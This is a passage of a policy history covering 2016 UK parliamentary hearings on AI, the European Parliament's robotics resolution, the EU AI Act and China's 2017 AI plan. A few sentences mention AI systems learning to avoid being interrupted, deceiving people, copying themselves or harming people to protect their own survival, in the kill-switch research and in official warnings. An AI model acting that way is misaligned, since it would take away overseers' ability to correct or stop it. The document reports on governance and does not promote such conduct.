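A 10 per cent chance by the end of 2029 was a little lower than a town's chance of a hundred-year flood over the same period, and governments build defences against such floods. The figures were also hard to reconcile with what Jennings had said. He was talking about machines that turn on people and Cotton-Barratt about machines that match them, so the two men were not flatly contradicting each other. But the younger people in the room could expect to be alive in 2050, and if human-level AI was as likely as not by then, Jennings needed a reason to think that the danger would come much later. He had offered only the difficulty of the science. Blackwood immediately repeated the 10 per cent figure to Moyes, who said that he had no idea about general intelligence, and the figure did not come up again.

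She then asked what legislators should do. On the long-term questions, Cotton-Barratt said, it was too early for a definitive answer, and "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". But they would soon be writing rules for the systems of the next few years, and he wanted them to take care that those rules would "remain robust to possibly quite radical improvements in capabilities", because arrangements tend to stick once they are in place. Later he gave an example of a rule that might last, which was that a machine may take small decisions alone but must meaningfully consult a person about large ones. Such a rule does not depend on how clever the machine is, whereas a rule that lets a machine act unsupervised because it is too limited to do much harm would fail as soon as the machine improved.

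Blackwood also asked whether it was too early to research how to check that learning systems do what they should. Cotton-Barratt replied that it would be too early for most technologies, since the research gets easier once there is something built to study. He made an exception for AI only because its effects might be so extreme. At the end of the hearing, he asked the government to support such work, in universities or through its own studies. He said that making machines act in line with human interests might turn out to be easy or hard, that reasonable people disagreed about which, and that nobody should assume it would be easy.

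When Matt Warman, a Conservative, asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, Cotton-Barratt thought that the data-ethics council already planned might be enough for a few years. His institute had gone further in writing, when it joined three other organisations concerned with catastrophic risks in proposing a commission on the Warnock model.

### The witnesses' case against early regulation

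At the second hearing, on 28 June, Blackwood again began with general AI. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, called it "a very distant prospect" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). He said recent progress had come less from fundamental advances than from finding narrow tasks with plenty of data, such as translation, and applying existing methods to them. On this view, a law on general AI would have had nothing to regulate yet, so the witnesses' arguments about regulation concerned narrow AI.

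Buckingham argued that because nobody yet knew how driverless cars would go wrong, Britain should test them openly, in controlled conditions, and write the rules when it had "more information about what the issues are". Buckingham thought too much red tape at the wrong time would stop the tests that supplied this information. Jennings objected to treating AI as one thing. A car and a phone that understands speech may share the same underlying methods, but only the car can run somebody over, so he wanted governments to regulate uses, not methods. The trade body techUK warned in writing that over-regulation could stifle innovation and lose Britain its lead. Nelson had already told the MPs that South Korea had been spending about $100 million a year on robotics for a decade.

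These arguments were about timing, and few witnesses opposed regulation itself. Nelson expected AI to need something like the Civil Aviation Authority eventually, and thought planning should begin at once. Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB complained that standards were already falling behind a new generation of robots designed to work alongside people. The Law Society said that if Parliament leaves a question to the courts, the law develops only after something has gone wrong, at the expense of the people affected.

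Buckingham was surely right about cars. A test track reveals faults while few people are at risk, and the regulator can act before millions of the cars are on the road. In July, while such cars were still in trials, the government proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover drivers who had handed full control to the car. Buckingham's approach works when failures come early and stay small. Jennings's approach also needs each system to have a known use, and the MPs had a recent example of a system without one.

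Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot, to see how people would talk to it. Users taught it to repeat vile remarks, and it lasted 16 hours. Dowd asked how a company with some of the smartest people in the world had failed to foresee this. Dave Coplin of Microsoft said that a scientist who builds such a thing is "naively wrapped up in the amazing technological progress". He added that Tay, as a research project, had not gone through the checks that a product would. Rules for particular uses would hardly have covered Tay, which could talk about anything and had no set job. The harm was slight, and Microsoft planned to bring Tay back with filters.

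The MPs came close to the long-term problem once more that day. Tania Mathias, a Conservative, asked how anyone could verify that a system which learns and adapts was still working as intended, and called this "the Hollywood question". Osborne said he did not think it was a Hollywood question. He called it critical to the whole field and said he was himself a critic of deep learning because its results were hard to verify. Mathias then asked whether people could build an intelligence aligned with human values. Osborne said the difficulty was understanding what human values are, and the exchange ended with a joke about "Tibetan AI".

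### What the MPs concluded

The committee agreed its report on 13 September and published it on 12 October, the date on the White House report's covering letter. Blackwood had left the chair in July, and the minutes of the September meeting do not list Stringer or Dowd among the five members present, though they may have commented on drafts. Mathias, as interim chair, told the press that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). Business Insider ran a more alarming headline, *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

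The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee judged it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but thought it vital to begin careful scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence for this work, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, people from industry and campaign groups, and members of the public. The Commission would draw up principles for AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The committee did not propose a budget, legal powers or a starting date.

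Blackwood had put the long-term question to three panels, so the committee had not ignored it. The introduction to its report quoted the warning by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The chapter on ethics and law described research by DeepMind and Oxford on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid this.

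But the committee set general AI aside. It took its working definition of AI, software that "specializes in a single area or task", from *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), a submission written for the futurist group Transpolitica. The definition was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it excluded general AI. In the ethics chapter, the committee quoted Cotton-Barratt on Go, privacy, transparency and Britain's lead in the field, but left out his dates, writing only that some of the more transformational effects "might still be decades away".

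The MPs' view of when general AI might arrive was a reasonable reading of the evidence. Every specialist in AI or robotics who addressed the question thought it was distant, and even the surveys suggested it was unlikely in the 2020s. It is harder to see why the MPs dropped Cotton-Barratt's practical advice, which did not depend on the date. They could have asked departments to write rules that would still work if machines became much more capable, which would have cost almost nothing. Their recommendations on research and funding were for a robotics leadership council, a national robotics strategy and a robotics institute, and did not mention the safety research he had asked for.

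The Commission might have made up for this. Its remit covered "potential developments" as well as recent ones. The MPs also raised the possibility of limits on AI's progress, which went further than the White House officials, who had proposed to watch for general AI but had not proposed any action in response to what they saw. If the government created the Commission, Britain would have a permanent body to consider the long-term question.

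### What became of the Commission

Alan Wilson, the Turing Institute's chief executive, wrote to the committee on 21 October that the institute would welcome the chance to lead the Commission's creation if the government took up the recommendation. Tech Monitor reported this as a big step towards a British AI ethics board, but ministers had not accepted the recommendation.

On 30 November the prime minister, Theresa May, mentioned the MPs' report in a reply to her science advisers, Walport and Rothwell, who had written to her about robotics and AI. In the letter, published by 10 Downing Street (2016), she summed up the report as a case for more coordination through a government strategy, and for skills in science and mathematics. Her summary was fair but covered only half the report. It left out the Commission and the MPs' lengthy complaint that ministers had promised a robotics leadership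 council in March 2015 and never set it up.

Ministers tended to refer questions about AI's wider effects to outside experts. Their first evidence to the inquiry listed the experts and institutions discussing the subject, and the MPs noticed that the government was not on the list. When asked in Parliament whether the White House's recommendations applied to Britain, a minister pointed to work by the Royal Society and the British Academy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The government formally responded to the MPs on 16 January 2017. The next day the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the best principles and the soundest regulation for AI.

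This expertise was mainly in data. On the day the MPs' report came out, the Royal Society (2016) announced the two academies' review of how Britain should govern the use of data, including machine learning. Controlling machines more capable than people is not a question of data governance in the way that privacy and consent are.

Ministers did not set up the standing Commission that the MPs had described. By mid-2018 they had set up or were setting up three other bodies, according to WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018): an AI Council, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The centre was closest to the MPs' idea, though its title referred to data rather than AI. The main purpose had become economic. The UK Government's *AI in the UK*, a reply to a House of Lords inquiry, introduced AI as a technology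 that could "drive efficiencies, boost productivity and accelerate innovation".

In November 2018, two years after the MPs reported, a minister told the Lords that the government had announced who would chair the AI Council, "which will go on to be set up", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). The Commons committee, since renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, opened another inquiry into AI, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 20 October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

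## The European Parliament's robot resolution and the law that followed

In Brussels, the politics of AI began with the question of who should pay when a robot hurts someone. Normally only the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), can propose an EU law, so members of the elected European Parliament (MEPs) who want one have to ask the Commission to draft it. In January 2015 Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on the legal problems of robotics and AI. According to *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), the group met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016 and heard from scientists, lawyers and other interested parties. The MEPs asked for legislation, whereas the White House had proposed to watch for general AI and British MPs had proposed a commission to study the subject.

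### How a warning shrank between draft and resolution

Mady Delvaux, a socialist MEP from Luxembourg, presented the committee's draft on 31 May 2016. The draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), began with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robot of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. A few clauses later, Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". She added that if people did not prepare, they might lose control of their creation and perhaps the ability "to ensure the survival of the species".

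Her requests were much more modest than her warning. She wanted legislation to start with civil liability, the rules on who compensates whom for damage, and to cover developments foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years. She also asked the Commission to update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict. This was a sensible way to legislate under uncertainty, and similar to what Cotton-Barratt had asked of British MPs a week earlier.

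The committee's members then rewrote the warning. In the amendments published by the European Parliament, three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, proposed deleting it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the "few decades" but cut everything about losing control. Delvaux kept the reference to losing control but changed the timeframe to "a long-term perspective". The adopted clause uses her timeframe and leaves out the loss of control, as Voss had proposed. It states only that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity", without saying why that might be a problem.

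None of these MEPs gave a reason for the amendment. Voss may have thought the danger was not real, or that it was real but did not belong in a text about compensation. The final resolution still reflects the long-term worry in two passages that were not in Delvaux's draft: a call for research into long-term risks and a statement that people must have control over intelligent machines "at all times".

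Delvaux's ideas about jobs fared worse. She had wanted governments to consider a basic income seriously, and companies to disclose how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots, but Parliament dropped both proposals. According to Insurance Journal (2017), she said she was disappointed that her colleagues had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market".

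### What Parliament asked for

Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. Much of it concerns a gap in the law on damages. A 1985 EU directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, but the victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Suppose a care robot leaves the factory working properly, learns unsafe behaviour in a family's home and drops a patient. The patient may be unable to show either that the robot had a manufacturing defect or that its owner was careless.

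The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) sets out two possible approaches to liability for harm caused by robots. Under strict liability, an injured person would have to prove only the injury and that the robot's malfunction caused it. Under a "risk management" approach, the person best placed to reduce the risk would pay, whether or not they had been negligent. MEPs left the choice to the Commission. They also wanted compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund to compensate victims when no insurance covered the harm.

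MEPs asked for an EU register of the types of advanced robots that needed one, and asked the Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI. The agency would have its own budget and technical staff, who would monitor robots in use and recommend rules. MEPs gave transport as an example of its work, which suggests they weren't designing it for superintelligence. Even so, it would have given the EU a permanent staff of experts, which the White House report had not proposed.

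Under a voluntary code of conduct attached to the resolution, engineers would make robots that serve people's interests, do no harm, leave people free to decide how to interact with them, and spread their benefits fairly. A model licence for designers adds "kill switches" and a rule that people must be able to tell when they are dealing with a robot. MEPs also answered Jim Dowd's question about Asimov's laws more clearly than his witnesses had at Westminster, writing that the laws "cannot be converted into machine code" and must therefore apply to the people who design, make and operate robots.

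Parliament's definition of a "smart robot" required "at least a minor physical support", meaning some kind of body. The register and insurance that MEPs proposed would not have covered a program that existed only as software, however capable it was. Some other passages did cover software. In one, MEPs asked that it always be possible to give the reasons for an AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life.

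The last of the six options that MEPs asked the Commission to study became famous. MEPs suggested that in the long run the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Companies already work in a similar way, since a company can hold money, sign a contract and lose a lawsuit without being human. Under this option combined with others on the list, each robot would have a fund behind it and a registration number that a victim could use to find the fund.

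### The vote and the Commission's reply

EU Reporter (2017) and other news outlets reported a vote of 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. An official European Parliament summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. On either count, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one.

The Parliament Magazine's account of the debate the day before does not mention superhuman machines. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, wanted her colleagues to focus on the robots that existed then, and thought the benefits far outweighed any risks. Kallas opposed both strict liability and electronic personality, because she thought people would not be active, empowered users if all the responsibility lay with manufacturers or robots. In *AI* (2017), the EPP Group, the largest party group, based its case for new rules on medical and factory robots that were "already an everyday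 reality".

Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, told MEPs that existing laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission was reviewing the 1985 directive. He did not promise a new directive, but said experiments would help the EU design a suitable legal framework later. Rob Buckingham had made much the same argument to British MPs about driverless cars. The Commission could refuse Parliament's request if it gave reasons. Delano, a Luxembourg magazine, had earlier reported that people in Brussels found the draft far-fetched and that the Commission did not seem eager to create an agency or draft a liability law. In March 2018 the European Commission (2018) invited applications to two expert groups, one on AI and one on liability.

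### The open letter against electronic persons

Nathalie Nevejans, a French law professor, organised an open letter to the Commission that spring. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, among them computer scientists, lawyers and company heads. By 8 June, 257 people had signed.

The letter's signatories thought MEPs had overestimated what robots could do. They wrote that Parliament's view of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (quoted in Cuddy, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, 2018). They also argued that a human being could still be held liable even if a robot was able to learn. One signatory explained the legal objection in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). If lawmakers model a robot's legal status on a human being's, the robot may acquire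 rights, which the signatories believed would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. This signatory also objected to Parliament's definition of autonomy as taking decisions "independently of external control or influence", because somebody has to build every robot.

Noel Sharkey, a retired professor of robotics at Sheffield, told Delcker that the proposal was a "slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". He also blamed Sophia, a humanoid show robot with Saudi citizenship, for giving lawmakers a false idea of the technology.

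Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, defended the idea. She argued that if an algorithm makes decisions by itself, it is no longer clear that its maker or owner should answer for them, and that a legal status like a company's would not mean the robot was conscious or could marry. Delvaux was more cautious. Hansens reports in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she replied that MEPs had only asked for a study of the option, and that she personally preferred to hold responsible the person best placed to prevent the risk. She told Delcker that they might conclude that electronic personality was a bad idea.

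Delvaux was right about the resolution, but her own draft explains some of the alarm. It would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations" and reduced other people's responsibility as a robot became more autonomous. Parliament removed the rights and reversed the rule on responsibility, so that a robot's trainer would bear more of it as the robot's autonomy grew. It kept an option to limit the liability of manufacturers who paid into a fund, which gave Sharkey's complaint some basis. But not all robot makers supported the idea. In 2016 Patrick Schwarzkopf of VDMA, a German industry association representing large robot manufacturers, called the draft bureaucratic and said such a framework might come "in 50 years, but not in 10 years".

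The signatories won the argument about personhood. In 2019 the Commission's liability experts concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, and in October 2020 Parliament agreed, in a resolution drafted by Voss. The liability law that MEPs had wanted took longer. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. In 2024, however, the EU replaced the 1985 directive with one that treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. National governments have until 9 December 2026, almost ten years after MEPs raised the problem, to put the new directive into their own law. A patient dropped by a care robot will then have a better case for compensation.

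### How the 2021 proposal sorted AI systems

The Commission proposed a much broader law, the AI Act, on 21 April 2021. Its drafters mostly regulated uses, as Nick Jennings had advised British MPs to do. They built the proposal around a system's "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider (usually the company that develops the system) specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company with a program for ranking job applicants would have gone through these steps:

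1. It checks that the program counts as AI. The definition covered software that engineers had built with certain techniques, including machine learning, to pursue objectives set by people.
2. It states the program's purpose, which here is to rank job applicants.
3. It compares that purpose with a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Ranking applicants is not on the list.
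4. It checks whether the purpose is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that already needs outside inspection, such as many medical devices, or if its use appears on a list covering eight areas, among them education, employment and policing. Ranking job applicants is on this list.
5. It meets the requirements for high-risk systems, judged against the stated purpose. The training data must represent the kinds of people who will apply, the program must be accurate enough for the job, and a person must be able to oversee and stop it.
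6. It certifies that the program complies, enters it in an EU database and puts it on sale.

Under this scheme the maker of a spam filter would have had no new duties, but a chatbot's maker would have had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

The method suits narrow AI. A program that ranks job applicants does nothing else, so a regulator can mostly tell from its purpose whom it might harm and how. The method also spares harmless software from regulation, which addresses the complaint that early regulation stifles innovation.

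A large language model does not fit these steps. Engineers train it on vast amounts of text, and it can then draft a letter, write computer code or rank job applicants, depending on what the user types. Its maker therefore has no definite purpose to state at step 2. Without one, nobody can say at step 4 whether the model is high-risk, or judge at step 5 whether its training data represent the right people. A recruitment firm that built its ranking program on the model would have to meet all the requirements, even though it had not trained the model and might have no access to the data. If the model could help someone make a weapon, that danger would come from its general ability and would not fall under any use on the list.

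The drafters had some chance to foresee the difficulty. In June 2020, ten months before the proposal, OpenAI had given outside developers access to GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks it had not been specially trained for. Few people outside the field had used it, and it made many mistakes. But unlike the chatbot Tay in 2016, it had no single purpose, so by 2021 the problem was no longer hypothetical.

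### Adding the models that had no purpose

National governments took up the problem before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. Their ministers meet in the Council of the EU, which shares the power to pass laws with Parliament. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed stating that a general-purpose system would not fall under the Act merely because someone put it on the market. France, which took the chair in January 2022, instead drafted duties for the makers of such systems.

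The ministers agreed their position on 6 December 2022. Makers of general-purpose systems would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might put those systems to a high-risk use, with the details to follow. The ministers had kept the purpose test but extended it to purposes that a customer might choose later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to have prompted a text that had taken months to negotiate.

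In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. The duties would apply whatever those companies used the models for. France, Germany and Italy objected in November, arguing that codes of conduct would be enough. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the AI Act became law in 2024.

The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The maker of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training material. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion), the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its maker must then test the model for dangers and reduce them,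 protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Computation is a crude measure of ability, but a regulator can apply the threshold without knowing how people will use the model.

The preamble to these rules lists dangers that deserve attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. Eight years after Delvaux's draft, the worry her colleagues had cut from it was back in an EU text, as part of the reasoning behind a binding law.

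The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The AI Office, which the Commission set up internally in 2024, does this work and is the nearest equivalent to the agency that MEPs requested in 2017.

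### Whether to act, and what to act on

Early beliefs about a technology may influence both whether a government acts and what it acts on. The two effects can be distinguished in the European case.

MEPs believed that superhuman AI was far away, but they still asked for a law because of cars, drones and care robots. American and British officials had similar beliefs about the distant future but did not ask for a comparable law, so those beliefs cannot explain the difference. MEPs also wrote in 2017 that they did not want Europe "to adopt and live with standards set by others", and the European Parliament (2019) called a common approach urgent because of heavy American and Chinese investment.

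Documents provide part of the evidence for how these views affected what the EU acted on. In their 2016 amendments, MEPs moved superhuman AI further into the future and removed the clause's reference to danger. In the resolution, the robots they wanted to register had bodies, and the law they wanted would look 10 to 15 years ahead, to between 2027 and 2032. General-purpose models arrived well within that period, so MEPs had chosen a reasonable horizon but expected the wrong kind of machine. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission also wrote its main rules for systems with a specific use.

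The Commission's officials may have chosen this design because they expected AI to stay narrow. This is an inference, as the proposal does not give that reason, and habit is another good explanation. EU law had classified medical devices by their intended purpose since 1993, and officials who had written product-safety rules for decades might have used the same method even if they had expected general AI soon. Habit and the expectation of narrow AI probably reinforced each other. A drafter who expected general-purpose systems within a few years would have had a strong reason to test the method on one, and would have found the problem that Slovenia tried to settle seven months later.

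The mistaken expectation delayed regulation, and the Commission got its powers over general-purpose models more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. But the delay might have been longer without the 2021 proposal, because when lawmakers decided to cover these models, they could add the rules to a bill already under negotiation.

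## AlphaGo and China's national plan of 2017

In July 2017, five months after the European Parliament asked for a law on robots, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many accounts trace the plan to March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a game that originated in China.

### Why experts had expected the win later

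Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround the other's stones. The rules are short, but there are more possible positions than atoms in the known universe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched enormous numbers of moves and replies and scored the positions they led to. Go had too many possibilities to search this way, because a player typically has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess. Go positions were also harder to score. A chess program can get a rough score by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value may depend on others far across the board. Strong players judged this partly by feel, which nobody knew how to turn into rules. Many experts therefore thought a program that could beat a champion was about ten years away.

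AlphaGo's engineers trained a neural network on records of human games, instead of trying to write the rules themselves, until it could suggest moves a strong player might consider. They then had the program play against itself and used those games to train a second network to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo still searched ahead, but mostly along promising lines. The experts had been right that the old method suited Go badly, but they had not foreseen how soon a better one would arrive.

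### How China received the matches

More than 280 million people in China watched the games against Lee Sedol, according to *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, peaked for the year just after AlphaGo won (Ding 2018, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*). In April military thinkers, including some from the body that commands China's armed forces, held a workshop on what the match meant for decisions in war.

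In May 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the 19-year-old Chinese player then ranked first in the world, at Wuzhen in eastern China. It won all three games, and Ke wiped away tears during the last of them. The Chinese government had banned news outlets from covering the match. Ding suggested that officials may have worried about national pride.

None of this shows that the Chinese public feared superintelligence. Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to young children in Wuzhen, had felt a sense of crisis after Lee Sedol's defeat, but he worried that AI would put an end to the game. By the time Ke lost, Qian was thinking about how AI could help people, he told MIT Technology Review in *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*.

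### What the State Council planned

The State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, less than two months after Ke's last game against AlphaGo. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). One trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion.

| By | China's position in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
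|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and rules in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's security |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws, norms and policies |

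These figures were ambitious. Ding compared them with a market researcher's estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. By that estimate, the industry would have to grow tenfold in three years to reach the first target.

The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition". It said that developed countries were using AI to strengthen their economies and protect their security, and that China had to seize the initiative. It acknowledged China's weaknesses, including a lack of original theory, high-end chips and top researchers. It proposed using AI in the armed forces, hospitals, courts and care for a rapidly ageing population. It also said AI would help the authorities notice changes in the public's mood and so keep society stable, a use that many people elsewhere would have considered a danger.

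Much of the document reads like a wish list. Rogier Creemers, one of its translators, wrote in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) that the plan was "not a moonshot", because a moonshot has one clear objective and this plan had dozens, with little explanation of how to reach them. He still expected the government to put considerable resources into it.

On safety, the drafters listed threats to jobs, privacy and existing law. They asked for research into who is liable when an AI system does harm, for safety laws that would start with self-driving vehicles and service robots, and for a code of conduct for designers. Regulators were to supervise AI from algorithm design to use. Most of this would have been familiar to the MEPs who had just voted for liability rules and a code for robot engineers. But the Chinese drafters also set dates for having laws in place,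 which neither the White House nor the House of Commons committee had done. Creemers and colleagues called this attention to regulation "uncommonly foresighted".

The plan does not forecast when general AI might arrive or discuss superintelligence. The drafters named "robot alienation" as a problem for countries to study together, without defining it. They may have meant machines that turn against their makers' purposes. They also wanted researchers to combine people and machines in systems whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but presented this as a goal, without any warning. For the long term, they told regulators to concentrate on social ethics.

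### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

Kai-Fu Lee wrote that AlphaGo's victories became China's Sputnik moment. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans were alarmed, and their government responded by creating NASA and paying for more teaching of science and mathematics. Gregory Allen, an American analyst, also compared AlphaGo's victories to Sputnik, in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center made the same comparison and added that most Chinese people had been confident no machine could beat a Go champion.

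The best evidence for the claim comes from two professors who advised the Chinese government on the plan. According to Ding, who cites a *New York Times* report, the professors called the match a Sputnik moment that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. They were in a position to know, but they were recalling a dramatic event more than a year later.

If the claim is that AlphaGo started China's AI planning, it is hard to reconcile with the dates of earlier Chinese policies. In July 2015, eight months before Lee Sedol lost, the State Council made stronger AI technology an objective for 2018, according to DigiChina's *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015). AI was a minor part of that policy, listed eleventh according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. In May 2016, only two months after the match,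 four central agencies issued a three-year plan for the AI industry, but the drafters presented it as a way of carrying out the 2015 policy and did not mention Go, as CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows. China's armed forces had started even earlier. Ding traced their growing investment in AI to the Pentagon's 2014 announcement that it would use new technology to keep its lead.

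In July 2016, four months after the match, the government announced 15 scientific "megaprojects", which receive substantial funding. AI was not among them until officials added it in February 2017. They may have settled the original list before AlphaGo won, but the omission does not suggest that the government was in a hurry.

The plan's scientific content also has a Chinese source. In December 2016 Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, a proposal with five themes: big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media systems, combinations of people and machines, and autonomous systems. The same five areas come first in the State Council's 2017 research programme.

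Other analysts emphasize the influence of American policy. By the end of 2016 the Obama administration had published three reports on AI, and Metz (2018), in *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, called the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to them. Elsa Kania, who helped translate the plan, told Metz that the American policies were "seemingly the impetus" for it. Ding found a large rise in Baidu searches for AI when the first report came out. He also warned that Americans may too easily assume that other governments react to events as their own would. Similar wording is weak evidence of copying when officials everywhere were reading the same research, but China gave AI megaproject status after the American reports were published.

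These explanations are compatible, and some people hold more than one. Allen and Kania argued in Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) that Beijing had borrowed from Washington. Kania also said that the match, and then the American reports, helped lead to the plan, according to Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*. AlphaGo probably helps explain why AI rose in two years from the eleventh item in an internet policy to a national plan of its own, but it explains much less about what the plan contained. Creemers and colleagues also thought the Ministry of Science and Technology had played a part, as it had been losing influence and stood to gain from a large programme.

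South Korea is a simpler example of a focusing event. The match spurred its government to commit 1 trillion won to AI research, according to Gabriele de Seta, who studies technology in China.

Kai-Fu Lee himself made a more careful claim than the slogan, writing that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik" but had lit a fire under China's technology community. Allen used the Sputnik comparison to argue that the United States needed its own surge of AI funding. According to American Affairs, American policymakers and commentators applied the slogan to their own country in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones.

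### Acting early without expecting general AI

None of these explanations requires anyone in Beijing to have believed that general AI was near. A year after the plan came out, Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision researcher and a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told China's most senior legislators that general AI was "still in its starting phase" and had a long way to go. According to Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, people had split into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", and the devil camp thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He listed loss of control among the possible social problems but devoted far more of his lecture to industry and competition.

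Tan's view of general AI was close to that of the White House in 2016. The Americans concluded that general AI should have little effect on policy, while the Chinese government drew up a 13-year programme. Beliefs about when general AI would arrive cannot explain that difference. The Chinese leadership saw AI as a source of growth and a field in which China was behind its rivals, and both were reasons to move quickly.

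China's wish to catch up also affected what kind of early action it took. It gave the government good reason to train researchers, pay for chips and write rules that make people willing to ride in driverless cars, but much less reason to prepare for a machine that nobody can control, and none to slow down. If the drafters knew the Obama reports as well as Kania thought, they had read that superintelligence might leave humanity extinct, but they left the subject out of the plan.

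### What the two countries have said about extreme risks since

Some Chinese experts were already worried about AI in 2017. Ding reported that a book from the research institute of the internet company Tencent called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, while other leading figures in the Chinese industry dismissed such talk.

By 2024, official documents in both countries addressed the subject. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and by experts likely to advise them. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such concern existed but not how common it was.

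The Chinese warnings came mostly from scientists. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote in a paper that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, a network-security specialist, had written in 2020 that AI systems might one day harm people to protect their own survival. The most official warning about losing control of AI came in 2024 from the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards, which told companies to be careful with AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The committee was also worried about losing control of what people could say. In the same document, it told companies to suspend users who repeatedly typed in illegal content, and it listed incitement to overthrow the socialist system among AI's main security risks.

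In the United States, elected politicians also spoke up. Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. Four senators warned that advanced AI could help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. Another group of four asked congressional committees to define general AI and work out how likely it was. In 2016, the White House had thought that task could wait.

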